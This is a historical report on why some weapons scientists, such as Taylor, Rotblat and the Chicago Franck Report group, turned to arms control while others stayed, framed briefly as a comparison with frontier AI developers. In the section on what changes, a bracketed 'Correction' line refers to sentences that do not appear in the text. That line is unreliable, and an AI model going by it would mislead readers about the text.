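# Weapons scientists who became arms-control advocates, and whether AI developers face the same conditions

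## What counts as a conversion, and how can we know that one took place?

Some of the scientists who designed nuclear, missile, biological and chemical weapons later campaigned to limit or abolish them, but most did not. Theodore Taylor, an American physicist, designed bombs at the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico from 1949 to 1956. By the mid-1980s he was calling for the elimination of all nuclear weapons. John Foster did similar work at a competing laboratory, Livermore in California. Taylor recalled in *Ted Taylor's Interview*, from Voices of the Manhattan Project, that people thought of them as rivals. Foster went on to direct Livermore and then to head research and engineering at the US Defense Department.

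Careers like Foster's are typical. In The Independent's *Theodore Taylor* (2004), Brian Cathcart observed that it was not unusual for veterans of the wartime bomb project to turn against the bomb, but that people who chose the work after Hiroshima rarely did. The difference between people like Taylor and people like Foster matters again because some developers of frontier AI (the most capable AI models) believe their product could be catastrophic and build it anyway.

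### The weapons and the laboratories

A fission bomb gets its energy from splitting uranium or plutonium nuclei. The bomb that destroyed Nagasaki exploded with the force of about 20,000 tons of TNT, or 20 kilotons. In a 1996 essay that Feiveson (2005) reprinted in *In Memoriam—Ted Taylor*, Taylor estimated that the Hiroshima and Nagasaki bombs each released nearly 4,000 times the energy of a chemical bomb of the same weight, and that together they killed more than 200,000 people.

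In a hydrogen bomb, a fission explosion sets off the fusion of light nuclei, and the yield can reach megatons, or millions of tons of TNT. Taylor's largest fission design yielded 500 kilotons in a 1952 test, according to *Ted Taylor, 1929-2004* (Lewis, 2004). Bravo, a hydrogen bomb that the United States exploded in the Pacific in 1954, yielded 15 megatons, 30 times as much as Taylor's design and 750 times as much as the Nagasaki bomb.

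Designers test a device to learn whether it works and how large an explosion it makes, but they also test out of curiosity. Taylor told the historian Richard Rhodes, in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Ted Taylor’s Interview*, that Los Alamos exploded some devices that nobody meant to put in the stockpile, just to find the limits.

Above-ground nuclear tests spread radioactive fallout through the air and into living things. Fallout from the Bravo test contaminated an inhabited atoll and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died. Von Hippel (2024) recounts in *Not just Oppenheimer* that roughly half the radioactivity from the big tests rose into the stratosphere and came down slowly over the whole planet. So a scientist could measure a harm from testing and object to it without objecting to the bomb.

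Missile defence systems, also known as anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, destroy incoming missiles. In *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too*, Gronlund (2023) explains why an arms controller would oppose them: a rival can respond to a defence by building more missiles, so neither side will accept limits on missiles unless both accept limits on defences.

J. Robert Oppenheimer ran Los Alamos, the design laboratory of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme. Livermore opened in 1952 as a second American weapons laboratory. Their Soviet counterpart was Arzamas-16, a closed town east of Moscow where Andrei Sakharov worked on the hydrogen bomb. The events of 1945 also involve the Metallurgical Laboratory at the University of Chicago, whose scientists designed the reactors that made plutonium.

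### Where the line runs

In this report, a conversion is a change by which someone who did technical work on a weapon comes to argue, publicly or to those in power, for limits on that kind of weapon. Stayers are scientists with similar work and knowledge who did not convert. Several kinds of conduct that people often call conversion lack one of the required elements, which are the technical work, the change, and the argument made to others.

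Refusing to join a weapons programme is not a conversion for someone who never worked on weapons. By May 1986, some 6,500 academic scientists and engineers had pledged to take no money from the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a missile defence based partly in space. Gronlund, who describes the pledge, credits such protests with real political effect.

A scientist who quits weapons work without arguing for arms control does not count as a convert. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, left Los Alamos in 1944 and took up the medical uses of radiation. He became a convert only in the next decade, when he helped Bertrand Russell recruit eminent scientists for a manifesto on nuclear war and then served as the first secretary general of the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed how to reduce the danger.

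Passing secrets to another state is different from advocating arms control. Klaus Fuchs, a member of the British team at Los Alamos, confessed in 1950 that he had given the Soviet Union the design of the Nagasaki bomb. Whatever he hoped to achieve, he helped a second government get the weapon and did not ask either government to limit it.

A scientist can feel deep remorse in private without acting on it. Leo Szilard asked his friend Edward Teller, later the leading champion of the hydrogen bomb, to oppose the immediate use of the atomic bomb. Teller replied in July 1945 that he had "no hope of clearing my conscience" and called the work terrible, but said he had decided to do nothing (Teller 1945, *Edward Teller’s Reply to Szilard’s Request*).

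Objecting from inside a weapons program is the hardest behavior to tell apart from conversion. In *A Petition to the President of the United States*, Szilard (1945) and 69 co-signers at Chicago asked President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless he had first published his surrender terms and Japan had refused them. A person can object to that use of the bomb and still want his country to have it. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) went further. They urged the Secretary of War to stage a demonstration instead of a surprise attack, and they sketched an international system for rationing uranium or accounting for every pound of it. Their argument qualifies as arms-control advocacy, but it is doubtful whether they had changed their views.

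### What changes, and how far

A scientist's stance on a weapon depends on his beliefs about the facts, his values, and what he thinks his role obliges him to do. Any one of these can change without the others. The Chicago group is a fairly clear case of the facts changing. Franck and colleagues wrote that their compelling reason for building the bomb so fast was fear that Germany would get one and use it without scruple. After Germany surrendered in May 1945, scientists with the same values as before could reach the opposite conclusion about using the bomb, so it is a little misleading to call their change of position a moral conversion.

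Taylor described his own change as one of values. He told Rhodes that he supported abolition because standing ready to kill millions of innocent people is evil, and that his case owed nothing to technical analysis. His account should be treated with some caution.

[Correction: the last sentence above, beginning "I would take this", is a drafting slip and should be deleted. The section continues from "and that was that."]

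In the 1950s, Taylor's mother wrote to ask why he worked on a project for killing as many people as possible. He answered that the bombs would make war impossible. This was a factual claim, and the Korean War had already given reason to doubt it. Part of what he later called a moral change may have been a change in his factual beliefs.

Scientists who knew much the same things disagreed about their role. On June 11, 1945, the Franck committee disclaimed any authority on national policy, but its members felt a duty to speak because they knew of a danger unknown to the rest of mankind. Five days later, four senior physicists advising the government wrote in *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945) that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in political and military problems. They had just recommended direct military use in the same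 report.

Teller changed his mind about whether scientists should speak out on policy. In 1945 he denied that they should have a voice in the bomb's use just because they happened to have developed it. In *Seven Hours of Reminiscences* (Teller, 1983), he held that scientists have an obligation to speak out when a political decision involves technical matters. He had meanwhile argued publicly for more weapons, so a scientist can adopt a new view of his role and become an advocate without converting to arms control.

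Converts also differ in how much disarmament they want. Sakharov told the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev in 1961 that most of the planned high-yield tests were unnecessary, and in 1963 the two superpowers banned all tests except those underground. Richard Garwin, who helped develop the hydrogen bomb, and Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, argued against missile defence in 1968. These are aims of arms control, which seeks agreed limits on testing, building, deploying or using weapons, but not their elimination. Taylor wanted abolition, the elimination of the whole class of weapons, and in 1992 he wanted it before 2000. He told Rhodes that he had argued fiercely about it with Garwin and Bethe, and that even Rotblat would leave some deterrent with the United Nations.

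*A Few Words About Ted Taylor* (Rodionov, 2006) groups Taylor with Rotblat, Garwin and Sakharov. A definition of conversion that required support for rapid abolition would include Taylor and few others. The drawback of a wider definition is that it covers people who wanted fewer nuclear tests as well as those who wanted to eliminate the weapons.

The influences that might separate scientists who converted from those who stayed fall into three groups. Personal factors are a scientist's temperament, convictions and ties, such as a mother who asks hard questions in her letters. Institutional factors are conditions in the workplace. At Chicago, for example, the main problems were largely solved before the war ended, and the slower pace gave people time to discuss the post-war world, according to an article in CERN Courier. Informational factors are what a scientist is able to learn. Under compartmentalisation,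 each worker learns only what his own task requires, so a designer may know one device intimately and never see the war plan it belongs to.

### Documents, memoirs and interviews

Since the definition depends on what someone argued to others, we can usually tell from dated public records whether a conversion took place. Taylor is a clear case. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Theodore B. Taylor, 1965* includes the citation of a government award for his "outstanding contributions to the design of nuclear weapons". By 1974 he was warning the public, through a book by the journalist John McPhee, that terrorists might steal nuclear material. In 1989 he published a study of how to verify the dismantling of warheads.

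It is much harder to establish when and why he turned. The Independent's obituary described an "epiphany", and the Los Angeles Times' *Theodore Taylor, 79; Atomic Bomb Builder Turned Anti-Nuke Activist* described a "near-religious conversion". Taylor himself gave several dates. He told Rhodes that he had held his moral view since 1965, the year of the award. In the 1996 essay, he dated his about-face to 1966, during a job at the Pentagon, and his persistent calls for abolition to the years after about 1980. Taylor (1994), in *Support of Proposition One*, dated his support for abolition to 1984 and said he had worked for tight international control before then. Lewis places his first doubts before 1956, after the birth of a daughter. Most of these accounts are consistent if Taylor changed his views in stages over two decades, in which case the epiphany was at most one of those stages.

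Sociologists of religion know how hard it is to explain a conversion from the convert's own account. In *The Convert as a Social Type*, Snow and Machalek (1983) drew on the talk of converts to a Buddhist movement and listed "biographical reconstruction" as one mark of a convert, meaning that converts reinterpret their past to fit their new outlook. McKinnon, in *The sociology of conversion narratives*, asks how a story told in the light of a conversion can explain that conversion. Researchers seldom have better evidence because, as Warburg notes in *Theorising conversion*, outsiders rarely record a conversion as it happens.

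Political opinions show a similar effect. *From Primary to Presidency* followed 602 US citizens through the 2016 election and found that their current attitudes strongly influenced how they remembered their past ones. Researchers at the UCI School of Social Ecology found that the more people's views of an event had changed, the less accurately they remembered their first feelings about it. Converts have by definition changed their views, and if they remember their old opinions as closer to their new ones than they were, they will date their doubts too early. Taylor's 1996 essay opens with nearly five years in which he says he felt revulsion at the bomb, before the fifteen in which he promoted it. The revulsion may well have been real, but a letter from 1945 would be far better evidence of it.

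Scientists who stayed in weapons work also revise their accounts of the past. In 1983 Teller wrote that he had been inclined to sign Szilard's petition and that Oppenheimer talked him out of it. But in his 1945 letter he told Szilard that he was not convinced, and that combat use "might even be the best thing" for teaching the public what another war would mean. Wellerstein (2012), in *Martian perspectives*, regards Teller's later claims to have opposed the bombing as revisionism. In Teller's partial defence, he expected Oppenheimer to see the letter and sent him a copy. That could explain a deferential tone, but it explains less well why he argued for using the bomb.

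Documents from the time also need checking. Teller's reply is dated July 2, but the request it answers is dated July 4. In Wellerstein's transcription, Teller promises to "keep working" if Szilard convinced him, but other copies have "quit working", which means the opposite.

Interviews can show what it was like to work somewhere, even when witnesses misremember what they did. Between 1961 and 1964 the historian Thomas Kuhn and his colleagues interviewed 100 people about the origins of quantum physics, and *Why would you expect me to remember that?* (Potters, 2026) describes how disappointed Kuhn was. Niels Bohr said it was silly to suggest that he had done a certain piece of early work, but archival papers later proved that he had. Yet many of the same witnesses vividly described the institutions where they had worked and the people they had worked with. By that standard, Taylor is a better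 witness to the excitement at Los Alamos than to the timing of his own doubts. The best evidence of what he believed in the 1950s would be his letters to his mother, which he was recalling some forty years later in the interview with Rhodes.

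## Why did so few scientists leave or object before the atomic bomb was used?

Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos in December 1944, and historians know of no other scientist who quit the laboratory on moral grounds before the bombing of Hiroshima. He waited forty years to publish his reasons, in *Leaving the bomb project* (Rotblat, 1985). At Chicago in the summer of 1945, dozens of scientists objected to the government's plans for the bomb without leaving their jobs, but hardly any of them wanted the government to promise never to use it.

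### Rotblat's own account

Early in 1939, in Warsaw, Rotblat found that a uranium nucleus gives off neutrons when it splits. Those neutrons could split more nuclei, and he calculated that the chain reaction might finish in under a microsecond, which would cause a huge explosion. In the National Security Archive's 1998 *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he said he tried to push the idea out of his mind because he felt a pure scientist should not make weapons. He also worried that German scientists would have fewer scruples.

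In April 1939 Rotblat moved to Liverpool to work under James Chadwick, the discoverer of the neutron. On a visit home that August he asked his old professor, Ludwik Wertenstein, whether he ought to work on a bomb. Wertenstein could find nothing wrong with the physics. He said he would not do such work himself and left the decision to Rotblat's conscience, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*, which the historian Martin Sherwin recorded in 1989. Within weeks Germany had overrun Poland, and Rotblat took Chadwick a research plan.

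Rotblat justified the work to himself as deterrence, reasoning that if Hitler got a bomb, only the threat of retaliation would stop him from using it. *leaving manhatten project* (Miller, 2005) quotes the passage of his essay where he says he never envisaged using the bomb, even against the Germans. This rationale gave him an unusually clear stopping point, because if Germany had no bomb there was nothing to deter.

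Rotblat reached Los Alamos early in 1944 with the British mission, headed by Chadwick, and stayed at the Chadwicks' house. General Leslie Groves, the army officer in charge of the Manhattan Project, often dined there. In *Rotblat Account*, a long extract from the essay, Rotblat recalls that at one of these dinners, in March, Groves said the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat had no illusions about Stalin, whose pact with Hitler had opened the way to the invasion of Poland, but the remark shocked him because thousands of Russians were dying every day on the Eastern Front while the Allies prepared to land in France.

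The Danish physicist Niels Bohr sometimes talked with Rotblat about the arms race Bohr expected between East and West. Rotblat was becoming convinced, from the size of the American effort, that Germany could not match it in the middle of a war. He stayed because he could not rule out that the Germans had found a shortcut. Late in 1944, Chadwick told him of intelligence that Germany was not working on a bomb, and Rotblat asked to leave.

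When Chadwick passed on Rotblat's request to leave, the head of intelligence at Los Alamos showed him a thick dossier that portrayed Rotblat as a spy. According to the dossier, Rotblat had arranged with a contact in Santa Fe to fly from England and parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He had in fact been visiting a woman in Santa Fe, with Chadwick's permission but against a security rule. In an unpublished article quoted in The Independent's *Sir Joseph Rotblat*, he called their talks a relief from work that made him unhappy and said they never discussed the project. The agents had invented conversations and given them dates, and Rotblat could prove that he had been elsewhere at the time.

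The intelligence chief conceded that the dossier was worthless but still forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving. Security officials threatened to arrest him if he told his colleagues, according to the New York Review of Books, whose contributor corresponded with Rotblat in his last years. Rotblat and Chadwick agreed on a cover story that Rotblat was worried about his wife in Poland. On the way home, a box with his research notes and letters disappeared from the train between Washington and New York, and he never got it back. The spying accusation kept him out of the United States until 1964, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History.

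Many of Rotblat's colleagues had also joined out of fear of Germany, and his essay gives several reasons why they stayed. The reason he heard most often was curiosity. These scientists wanted to see whether a test would confirm the calculations, and they put off debating the bomb's use until afterward. Others accepted the argument that the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the project should stop but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought all these people together were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let someone else decide how to use their work.

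He was poorly placed to judge how common each motive was. Once he had announced that he was leaving, he could not discuss the subject, so he relied on earlier conversations and on others long after the war. His list of motives is probably better evidence than his estimate of how many people had no scruples at all.

### How far the account holds up

Nobody has confirmed the Groves remark. Chadwick, the only other listener Rotblat names, died in 1974, eleven years before the essay appeared. Rotblat told Sherwin that he might have mentioned it at the time to one colleague, Martin Deutsch, but was not sure. His accounts of the remark also varied. In the essay, subduing the Soviets was the bomb's "real purpose", though he warned that he was not giving Groves's exact words. The Department of Energy's *Joseph Rotblat* quotes a 1986 interview in which it was "the whole purpose". Three years later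 he told Sherwin that Groves had called it one purpose of the project. If it was the whole purpose, the scientists had joined under false pretences, but Groves may only have been planning ahead for one use of the bomb against a future rival.

The dinner could have happened. Groves's appointment book shows him at Los Alamos on March 1–3 and again on March 25–29, 1944, as the historian Stan Norris pointed out in a comment on Wellerstein (2012), *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*. Groves certainly held the opinion. He testified in 1954 that he had regarded Russia as the enemy within about two weeks of taking charge and had run the project on that basis. Wellerstein finds the remark plausible but a little "too perfect".

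The remark's influence on Rotblat's decision to leave is also doubtful. *A US-centric History of Physicists' Nuclear Disarmament Advocacy* (von Hippel, 2023) gives it as his reason. But Rotblat stayed for eight months after hearing it, and he told the New York Review's contributor that he decided to leave because of the news about Germany.

The date of that news is uncertain too. Rotblat told Sherwin that it came in October 1944 and held to this when questioned, but the Department of Energy says November. Sherwin was surprised because the first direct evidence came from Alsos, an American mission that followed the advancing armies to look for German nuclear research. According to Norris, Groves himself became convinced in late November or early December. Chadwick may have had earlier, weaker intelligence. Rotblat may also have misremembered the date, as he did when he told Sherwin that he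 reached Los Alamos in January 1944. Groves's appointment book shows that Rotblat was in Washington on February 25, on his way there.

According to Wellerstein's report of a talk by Andrew Brown, Rotblat's biographer, Rotblat was to some extent pushed out of the project. Late in 1944 Groves was in a dispute with the British over French scientists on the project, who wanted to return to liberated Paris and see their former chief Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a Communist. Chadwick could ease the dispute by removing everyone in his delegation who was not British, including Rotblat, who had refused to give up his Polish citizenship. Brown (2025), in *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, adds that Chadwick saw "very obvious advantages" in having Rotblat back at Liverpool, where nobody else had as much experience with the cyclotron. This is hard to reconcile with Rotblat's memory that Chadwick was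 unhappy about his request to leave and warned of trouble with the Americans. Brown concludes that the circumstances were far more complicated than the essay suggests, "but no less noble".

Rotblat also had family reasons. His wife, Tola, had been too ill to travel in August 1939, and her last letter to him was from that December. He had kept his citizenship because he meant to go home. He did not learn until the spring of 1945 that the Nazis had murdered her at the Belzec camp, as the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spotlight* recounts. He told Sherwin that the cover story about her was partly true, and he warned at the start of the essay that leaving out personal elements did not mean they were unimportant.

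Documents may never show how much his family counted in Rotblat's decision to leave. He and Chadwick had agreed to give out a personal reason, so an official paper from 1944 that gives his wife as the reason would not show whether his conscience was the real cause. His own papers might have helped, but most of what he wrote at Los Alamos was presumably in the lost box, and Cambridge University Library lists only a small group of papers from his work there. *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) reports that papers in the archive contradict some parts of his account.

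None of this gives much reason to think Rotblat invented his objection. He gave the same main reason in 1985, 1989, 1998 and 2005, and it fits the date he left. But he probably had several reasons for going, and his employer had reasons to let him go. We also can't be sure he was the only one, because another scientist could have left for similar reasons, under a similar order to keep quiet, and never written about it.

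### What the Chicago scientists asked for

Scientists at Chicago objected collectively and left dated documents. *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* (Byers, 2002) describes how younger scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory held seminars on the bomb's consequences, although the Army had ordered them to meet only in twos and threes. One of them, John Simpson, recalled not knowing that senior colleagues such as James Franck and Leo Szilard were already working on the same questions.

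In March 1945 Szilard wrote a memorandum for President Roosevelt warning that the bomb would in time endanger the United States, since an enemy could smuggle bombs into American cities by truck and set them off later. Roosevelt died on April 12 before seeing it. Szilard took it instead to James Byrnes, soon to be Truman's secretary of state, and remembered Byrnes saying that having the bomb would make the Russians "more manageable". If Szilard remembered correctly, Byrnes shared at least part of the view that had shocked Rotblat.

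The Franck Report followed on June 11, from a committee of seven that included Szilard and the chemist Glenn Seaborg. It opposed an unannounced attack on Japan, mostly because the committee expected that the United States would lose support around the world, set off an arms race and spoil the chance of an agreement on international control. It proposed a demonstration in an uninhabited place and did not rule out dropping a bomb on Japan later. Von Hippel quotes a passage that calls for weighing American and foreign opinion before that decision, so that other nations could share the responsibility for it.

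Arthur Compton, the physicist in charge of the Chicago project, sent the report to Secretary of War Henry Stimson. In a covering memo, he complained that the report ignored the lives the bomb might save, a criticism Byers considers mistaken. He also assured Stimson that a panel of senior scientists would reply in a few days. Compton and Oppenheimer both sat on that panel, which endorsed direct military use four days later.

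Szilard then tried a petition. His first version, dated July 3, described atomic bombs as chiefly a means of annihilating cities and asked Truman to rule out their use in the present phase of the war. He softened the text to attract more signatures. The final version, dated July 17, allowed for using the bomb if Japan refused published surrender terms, but still asked Truman to weigh his moral responsibilities before deciding. Szilard doubted that a petition would change the outcome, but he thought it important for a large number of scientists to put their moral opposition to using the bombs "clearly and unmistakably on record."

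Groves was meanwhile looking for grounds to act against Szilard. On July 4 he wrote to Lord Cherwell, Churchill's science adviser, to ask about Cherwell's 1943 meeting with Szilard. *Groves Seeks Evidence, July 4, 1945* explains that Groves could have charged Szilard under the Espionage Act if Szilard had mentioned anything secret there. Szilard's petition went up the chain of command through Compton. Groves's office held it until August 1 and then passed it to Stimson's office, while Truman was at the Potsdam conference. Truman almost certainly never saw it.

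A petition attracts people who already agree with it, so the poll that Farrington Daniels, the laboratory's director, took on July 12 is a better guide to opinion at Chicago. Daniels gave 150 scientists five options:

| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way would best bring a prompt surrender at the least cost in American lives | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
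| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese observers, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but make no military use of it | 16 | 11% |
| Keep it as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

In a July 1945 poll of 150 scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, five in six chose an option that included a demonstration of the bomb. But 87 percent chose an option that allowed full military use if Japan still refused to surrender, and only the remaining 19 scientists voted against any military use in that war. The most popular option, a "military demonstration in Japan," was also ambiguous, since it might mean an explosion over an empty bay or an attack on a naval base.

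Later accounts tend to make the dissent look larger than it was. For example, the Federation of American Scientists' *American Scientists and Nuclear Weapons Policy* states that seventy scientists signed the Franck Report, which was the work of seven. It was Szilard's petition that seventy signed, and it asked for something different.

### Los Alamos, where the work was not finished

Scientists at Los Alamos talked about politics but mostly avoided discussing the bomb. Rotblat told Sherwin about evening discussions among twenty or twenty-five people, sometimes including Oppenheimer or Bohr, on questions such as whether to divide Germany after the war. Sherwin remarked that these talks had left no written record and that the people he interviewed remembered them only vaguely.

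Robert Wilson, who headed the cyclotron group, called a meeting to discuss the impact of "the gadget", the scientists' name for the bomb, on civilisation. It probably took place in the winter or early spring before Germany's surrender, though participants later disagreed about the date and about how many people came. Wilson remembered that Oppenheimer had tried to talk him out of holding it, then turned up and won the audience over. The founding conference of the United Nations was due to open in April 1945. Oppenheimer argued that if the war ended with the bomb still secret, the new organisation would plan for peace without knowing about it, and the next war would be nuclear. His argument gave people who were worried about the bomb a reason to finish it quickly.

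Rotblat had worked in Wilson's group, as Brown mentions, so the one scientist who left over the bomb's purpose was a close colleague of the one who called a meeting about its consequences. But Rotblat was under orders not to tell Wilson why he had left. If he had been free to explain, scientists at Los Alamos would have known of at least one colleague who thought the work should stop when the German threat did.

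Szilard sent his petition to Edward Teller at Los Alamos, but nobody circulated it there. Teller consulted Oppenheimer, who objected to scientists using their standing to make political pronouncements. Oppenheimer had by then spent weeks advising the government on the use of the bomb as chairman of the senior scientists' panel, so in practice he was objecting to other scientists giving political advice.

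Compton and Oppenheimer both favoured direct military use, but they handled dissent differently. Compton forwarded the petition and, grudgingly, the Franck Report, and had Daniels take the poll. Oppenheimer dealt with his staff's doubts in person, either answering them or discouraging people from writing them down. The directors therefore account for some of the difference between the two laboratories' surviving documents, and the lack of a Los Alamos petition does not prove that nobody there would have signed one.

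### Time, secrecy and momentum

The usual explanation for the contrast between Chicago and Los Alamos is that Chicago had finished its main task and Los Alamos had not. The dates fit this explanation. Chicago's discussions picked up in 1944, as its scientists ran out of reactor problems to solve, while Los Alamos was racing to assemble the bombs until July 1945. Richard Feynman had been a young physicist at Los Alamos, and Byers cites a BBC interview from late in his life in which he said, with some regret, that in the rush he had forgotten to think about why he had joined.

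But Chicago and Los Alamos differed in other ways too. Chicago had Szilard, who had been thinking about the politics of the bomb for longer than almost anyone. Several of its leading dissenters were European émigrés, and Byers considers the suggestion that Europeans trusted governments less than Americans did, though she notes that many Americans agreed with Franck. Chicago's scientists had also finished their reactor designs, so they could all have resigned without much delaying the bomb. A walkout at Los Alamos would have delayed it, and objecting there meant thinking about whether to stop one's own work. Spare time probably helped the Chicago group to organise, but two laboratories are too few to separate its effect from those of the other differences.

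Compartmentalisation explains the silence of most of the workforce. Mental Floss' *I Will Have Nothing to Do with a Bomb!* estimates that some 130,000 people took part in the project and says the vast majority had no idea what they were building. They could hardly have objected to it. Compartmentalisation explains much less about the scientists, who were best placed to object and knew they were making a bomb. *The early development of neutron diffraction* reports little compartmentalisation within the Chicago project's scientific groups. Los Alamos held weekly colloquia for its scientists, which Rotblat attended.

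The scientists knew little about German progress or what the government intended to do. Rotblat heard about Germany early because he was close to Chadwick, who saw high-level intelligence. Norris believes that Groves tried to limit how far the news spread to keep the scientists working. At Chicago, Compton told senior staff that a committee was advising on the bomb but apparently did not tell them that it favoured immediate use. Mian, Prager and von Hippel (2021), in *Once More Into the Breach*, point out that physicists' wartime attempts to change nuclear policy were all made in secret and all failed. In 1944, Bohr pressed Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb. When Einstein suggested that scientists contact colleagues abroad on their own, Bohr replied that they should keep to the security rules.

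Secrecy of this kind could explain why nobody followed Rotblat in December 1944, but not why so few left or objected the following summer. Everyone in the project learned from the newspapers on May 8, 1945 that Germany had surrendered, 90 days before Hiroshima. In those 90 days, scientists in Chicago produced the report, the petition and the poll, but there is no record of anyone at Los Alamos resigning on moral grounds.

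The remaining explanation is that scientists wanted to finish a problem they had nearly solved. Rotblat heard this reason more than any other. In the 1998 interview, he said people felt that, having gone so far, they wanted to see whether the theory worked. Wilson said decades later that he wished he had walked away when Germany fell, but that the idea had not occurred to him at the time. These are recollections, and scientists who regret a choice may prefer to say that they were swept along by the work than that they approved of its purpose. But if the explanation is right, people should have started to argue once they had their answer. They got it on July 16, 1945, when the first test succeeded, and Hiroshima was bombed three weeks later, which left little time to organise. Von Hippel counts hundreds of younger project physicists who mobilised for international control after the bombings,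 and the first chairman of the federation they set up came from Los Alamos. Many people there therefore did care about the consequences, but they did not act on that concern until the bomb had been used.

Momentum does not easily explain why nobody else left when Rotblat did in the winter of 1944, though. The laboratory was still far from making implosion work. The Nagasaki bomb depended on this method, which used explosives to squeeze plutonium.

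### After the German threat had gone

The scientists and the government never had quite the same reason for building the bomb. *Nuclear archaeology reassesses Heisenberg's last reactor experiment* describes how the Americans saw themselves as catching up with a German lead between 1939 and 1942. Germany gave its nuclear research a lower priority after military setbacks in 1942. But by May 1943 the committee overseeing the American project was discussing a Japanese fleet as the first target. Historians who have searched the documents find no sign that anyone systematically considered using the bomb in Europe. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that they might use it against Japan.

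Groves expected the project to continue after Germany's defeat. On March 27, 1945, the undersecretary of war asked him whether anyone was flinching from using the bomb, and Groves said he had heard no such rumours. According to his note of the conversation, which Byers quotes, the two men agreed that the end of Germany "would remove the race element" but not the need to go ahead. Nobody had told the scientists that the project would stop when the race with Germany ended, and few of them seem to have asked whether it would.

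The war with Japan gave scientists who had joined because of Germany another reason to continue just as the first was running out. Rotblat said in 1998 that many colleagues changed their minds about the bomb when they learned how Japan treated its prisoners, and came to think they might have to use it to end the war quickly. He thought this was true even of Oppenheimer. The argument was respectable, and people could sincerely hold it without noticing that it was new. But once the purpose became using a bomb rather than preventing its use, they lost their original point at which to stop. Those who still had doubts could turn to Oppenheimer's argument about the United Nations or decide to wait for the test.

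The end of the German threat mattered only to someone who had made that threat a condition for doing the work and had not found another reason to continue. Rotblat said he had spent months in 1939 working out the one circumstance in which he could build a bomb, and he may have felt its disappearance more sharply as a result. He also told Sherwin that he felt extra responsibility because he had started the work in England, whereas most of the others had been recruited.

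Rotblat was also better placed to leave. He answered to Chadwick, not Oppenheimer, had a post waiting for him in Liverpool, and wanted to return to Europe anyway. An American physicist who shared his doubts would have had fewer of these advantages. Rotblat stayed in nuclear physics after leaving Los Alamos, and Brown notes that for some years after the war he taught the subject to people he knew would work on the British bomb. His decision to campaign against nuclear weapons came after Hiroshima.

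When Sherwin asked what had set him apart, Rotblat said that people react differently to the same events because of many small influences, and that in a large group somebody is bound to be at one end of the range. In 1985 he wrote that, because he was not an absolute pacifist, he could not guarantee that he would behave differently in a similar situation.

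## Why did physicists who opposed the hydrogen bomb go on to help build it?

In October 1949 a committee of scientists and engineers chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer advised the US government not to develop the hydrogen bomb. Less than two years later the committee backed a new design for it. Hans Bethe, who had argued in public that the bomb was immoral, helped turn that design into a weapon. In 1954 Oppenheimer and Bethe still said that the world would have been safer if neither side had built the bomb.

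### The advice of October 1949

The Soviet Union tested its first fission bomb in August 1949. That autumn Edward Teller and Lewis Strauss called for full-scale work on the hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super. Strauss was a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over the American bomb programme in 1947. The Commission asked its General Advisory Committee whether to begin an "all-out" effort at once. Eight of the committee's nine members met in Washington on October 29 and 30.

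The proposed hydrogen bomb would release 100 to 1,000 times the energy of existing bombs and devastate 20 to 100 times the area. In the part of the report on which all eight members agreed, the General Advisory Committee (1949) said that the fuel would be deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Igniting it would almost certainly take some tritium, a form that ignites more easily. Once designers had solved ignition, they could make the explosion as large as they liked by adding more deuterium, which is cheap. Only a full test could show whether a design worked. The members still thought success within five years was more likely than not.

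None of the eight would endorse a high-priority programme, and all hoped the world could avoid the weapon. They did not object to nuclear weapons in general. In the same report, they asked for more effort on tactical bombs and said they were not satisfied with the rate at which fissionable material was being produced.

They disagreed about how firmly to refuse. Six members, including Oppenheimer and the Harvard president James Conant, wanted an unqualified commitment never to produce the Super. They argued from consequences, saying that the danger to mankind far outweighed any military advantage and that a bomb without a size limit "might become a weapon of genocide". They added that the bomb might not work, that the Soviets might not have one within a decade, and that an American programme would not deter them from trying. If the Soviets did use one, the United States could retaliate with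 its large stock of fission bombs.

The physicists Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi wrote a separate annex in stronger moral language. They called the bomb "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted the president to tell the world that starting to develop it was wrong on fundamental ethical principles. Yet they asked for a weaker commitment than the majority did, because they would have made American restraint depend on the Soviet response. They proposed that the United States invite other nations to join it in pledging not to build such weapons, and thought the pledge could work without inspectors because existing instruments would probably detect a test.

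So each annex combined a moral judgement with something that could change. The majority relied partly on predictions about physics and Soviet progress that might prove false, and Fermi and Rabi's policy might no longer apply if Moscow refused the pledge.

The Commission usually decided questions about new weapons itself, but it told the president that it could not make the final decision on this one, according to the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*. In late January 1950 Truman announced that the United States would go ahead, and he directed the committee not to discuss its reasons. Its members had wanted the government to declassify enough for a public statement about the bomb, but their report stayed secret until 1974. Most of the physicists Los Alamos recruited in 1950 therefore had to decide without reading the best arguments against the work.

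### Bethe's refusal and his return

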